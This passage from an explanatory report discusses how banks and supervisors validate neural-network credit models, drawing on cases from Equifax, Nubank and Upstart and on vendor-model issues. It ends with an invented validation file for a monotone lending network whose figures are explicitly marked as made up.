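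Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, has sold credit scores from constrained neural networks since 2018 under the name NeuroDecision. Its US patent *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, granted the same year, describes the central idea. The developer trains a network, checks whether each input has a monotonic relationship with the risk score, and adjusts the network repeatedly until it does. Chen and Ye pursued the same aim with penalties. The adjusted network also supplies the reasons for a refusal. The patent is evidence of a method but not of a sound model, because a patent office examines whether an invention is new and useful, not whether a bank should lend on it.

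*Your Spending Needs Attention*, the study of transaction histories discussed in the section on accuracy, came from Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Nubank told investors that it was using its transformers to decide on increases in credit card limits. These decisions concern existing customers, whose transactions the bank can already see, and the bank can partly reverse a wrong increase by lowering the limit again. A wrong refusal of a new applicant is harder to correct, because the bank never learns that it was wrong.

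Upstart, a US company that supplies a lending model to banks and credit unions, has described its models as combining several techniques, including neural networks. In 2017 and again in 2020, the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, a promise not to bring certain fair-lending cases over its model. In 2022, Upstart wanted to add many new variables. The bureau said it would need time to review them, and Upstart asked it to end the arrangement so that it could add them without waiting. The letter had limited only the CFPB's enforcement of fair-lending laws and did not certify the model, which later changed.

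| Company | Decision | Main supervisor | What is public about validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Scores that lenders use to judge applicants | CFPB for the bureau, each lender's own supervisor for its use of the score | The method for enforcing monotonicity |
| Nubank | Card limits for existing customers | Central Bank of Brazil | Gains in accuracy over boosted trees |
| Upstart | Approval and pricing of consumer loans | Each partner bank's or credit union's own supervisor | Some results on access and fairness that it reported under the no-action letters |

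None of these companies appears to have published a complete validation report. That is normal, because a report would help competitors and people trying to trick the model, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the validators did a good job. US examination reports are also confidential, so a supervisor might have examined any of these models and found it satisfactory, or found problems and settled them in private.

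Bank validators have published more about methods than about their own models. The work of Sudjianto and colleagues on ReLU networks is good evidence that people with bank validation experience can examine a small network thoroughly, but not that Wells Fargo, where two of the researchers worked, uses such a network to decide on loans.

### When the vendor keeps the code

Many lenders will buy a network instead of building one, and the vendor may keep its code, data or method secret. The FDIC and the other two supervisors acknowledge this in the April guidance but conclude that the same principles apply. They recommend that a bank understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and justify any changes made for the bank. The bank's own staff or an outside party can validate the model.

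On 11 September 2026, the three supervisors and the National Credit Union Administration proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November, they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They have not yet issued a final version.

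How much a bank can learn about a vendor's model without its code depends on whether the bank can choose the inputs. If it can submit altered applications, it can add one late payment to each of several thousand real ones and see whether any score improves. If the vendor calculates the score from its own records and returns only a number, the bank cannot change the inputs. It can still compare people with and without late payments, but those people also differ in other ways.

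A vendor's network is easier to check if it is monotone by construction. An outside reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement, read the code that sets the weights and confirm for the bank which way each constrained input moves the score. The bank doesn't need to see the weights, but it does need to know that it is using the version the reviewer read. It can check this by scoring the same 1,000 test applications every month. If any score changes, the vendor has changed the model.

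A vendor's secret data are a bigger problem than its secret code. Suppose a bank scores 5,000 of its past loans with a vendor's network, which predicts an average default rate of 4 percent, or 200 defaults. The bank actually had 290. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so the network underestimates defaults among this bank's customers. The bank could add 0.4 to every borrower's log-odds of default, which would raise the predicted total to about 290 without changing the direction of any input's effect.

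But the total can be right for the wrong reasons.

| Borrowers | Number | Vendor's prediction | After adding 0.4 | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 4,500 | 3% | 4.4% | 3% |
| Short credit history | 500 | 13% | 18% | 31% |

The vendor's network was accurate for people with long credit histories until the adjustment. For people with short histories, the adjusted figure is still far too low. If the vendor had disclosed that its training data contained few people with short histories, the bank would have known to check that group. Without that disclosure, the bank has to search its own loans group by group, which it cannot do for a product it has never offered.

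### A validation file for one network

The following file is for an invented bank with $60 billion in assets that wants to use a monotone network for personal loans of up to $20,000. No supervisor prescribes this format, and all the figures are made up.

**Purpose.** The network predicts whether an applicant will fall 90 days behind within 24 months. The bank will use the prediction to approve loans and set interest rates. The file also lists uses the network is not meant for, such as business loans or card limits, because the supervisors recommend further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. The bank expects to lend $2 billion a year using the network. Under the guidance, a model's materiality depends on the amount and importance of the lending, and here both justify a thorough validation.

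The bank trained the network on 300,000 loans made from 2018 to 2022 and tested it on 60,000 made in 2023. The file gives the date each column's value became available, so a validator can rule out information recorded after the decision. Because many borrowers could postpone payments during the pandemic, the developer trained the network with and without the loans from those years and reported which predictions changed.

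The file also has to state that the bank refused 45 percent of applicants, and what the developer assumed about them.

Ten of the 14 features have an expected sign. Experienced lending staff wrote down each sign and the reason for it before anyone trained a model, and the file records their disagreements. It also lists any sign that the developer later dropped, with the evidence. For the other four features, it shows how the estimated risk changes over each feature's whole range for several types of borrower.

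**Architecture and benchmarks.** The developer fitted three other models to the same loans. The last column shows how many of the 60,000 test loans each model would decide differently from the network if all the models approved the same number of loans.

| Model | AUC on 2023 loans | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.782 | 3,660 |
| Boosted trees with the same ten signs | 0.791 | 1,800 |
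| Monotone network | 0.792 | |
| Ordinary network | 0.793 | 1,620 |

Imposing the signs barely reduces the network's accuracy here, but the network is hardly more accurate than the boosted trees, so accuracy is no reason to prefer it. This bank prefers the network because the bank sets interest rates from the estimated risk and does not want them to jump at a tree's thresholds. If the bank only applied a cut-off to the estimated risk, this argument would be weak, and the validator should ask why the bank did not choose the trees.

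The developer should make a similar comparison for depth. If a network with one hidden layer does as well as a network with three, the bank should use the one-layer network.

The validator learns more by comparing the network with the scorecard on the loans where they disagree. The network alone would approve 1,830 of these loans, and 110 of those borrowers defaulted, while 165 defaulted among the other 1,830, which only the scorecard would approve. The validator would also read a sample from both groups to see what kind of borrower the network is more likely to approve.

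The network's design guarantees the direction in which inputs such as card use affect estimated risk, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the software that processes an application first. Suppose this software replaces a missing card limit with the highest past balance, as in the FDIC's example from the first section. Two people each owe $1,000. One has never owed more than $1,250 and appears to use 80 percent of the limit. The other once owed $4,000 and appears to use 25 percent. The person who once owed more gets the lower estimated risk, even though the network is monotone in card use. The validator therefore changes the original application, not the network's input, and checks the final decision.

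The next check is on the sizes of the effects. Of the test borrowers, 4,000 had exactly one late payment and an otherwise clean record. The network predicted that 7 percent of them, or 280, would default, and 310 did. If the 7 percent estimate were right, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 16. This is not strong enough evidence to reject the network, but the bank should watch this group.

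The developer also trains the network with 20 different seeds. For 1,200 of the 60,000 borrowers, at least five of the 20 networks disagree with the majority. The file describes these borrowers and includes a proposal that an employee review applications like theirs. It also contains tests of the reasons given to refused applicants. The validator has to repeat these tests whenever the network or the method for choosing reasons changes.

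**Limits and conditions of use.** The validator approves the network subject to conditions that staff can check without understanding it:

- If an applicant has a value outside the range in the training data, an employee decides.
- For the first year, the bank makes no more than 500 loans to people whom the old scorecard would have refused, and picks them at random from those whom the network would approve.
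- If the approval rate moves by more than three percentage points in a month, or more than 1.5 percent of new borrowers miss their first payment, the scorecard takes over until the validator finds the cause.
- The approval covers one set of weights. Retraining the network means repeating the tests.

The 500 loans are the only part of the file that can produce evidence about people the bank used to refuse. At the expected default rate of 8 percent, about 40 would default. If 60 do, the bank learns, before lending to thousands of these applicants, that the network underestimates their risk of default.

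The file should end with the validator's unresolved objections and the name of the manager who accepted them. An examiner could then pick one objection, such as the lack of a long recession in the data, and ask that manager what the bank would do if unemployment doubled.
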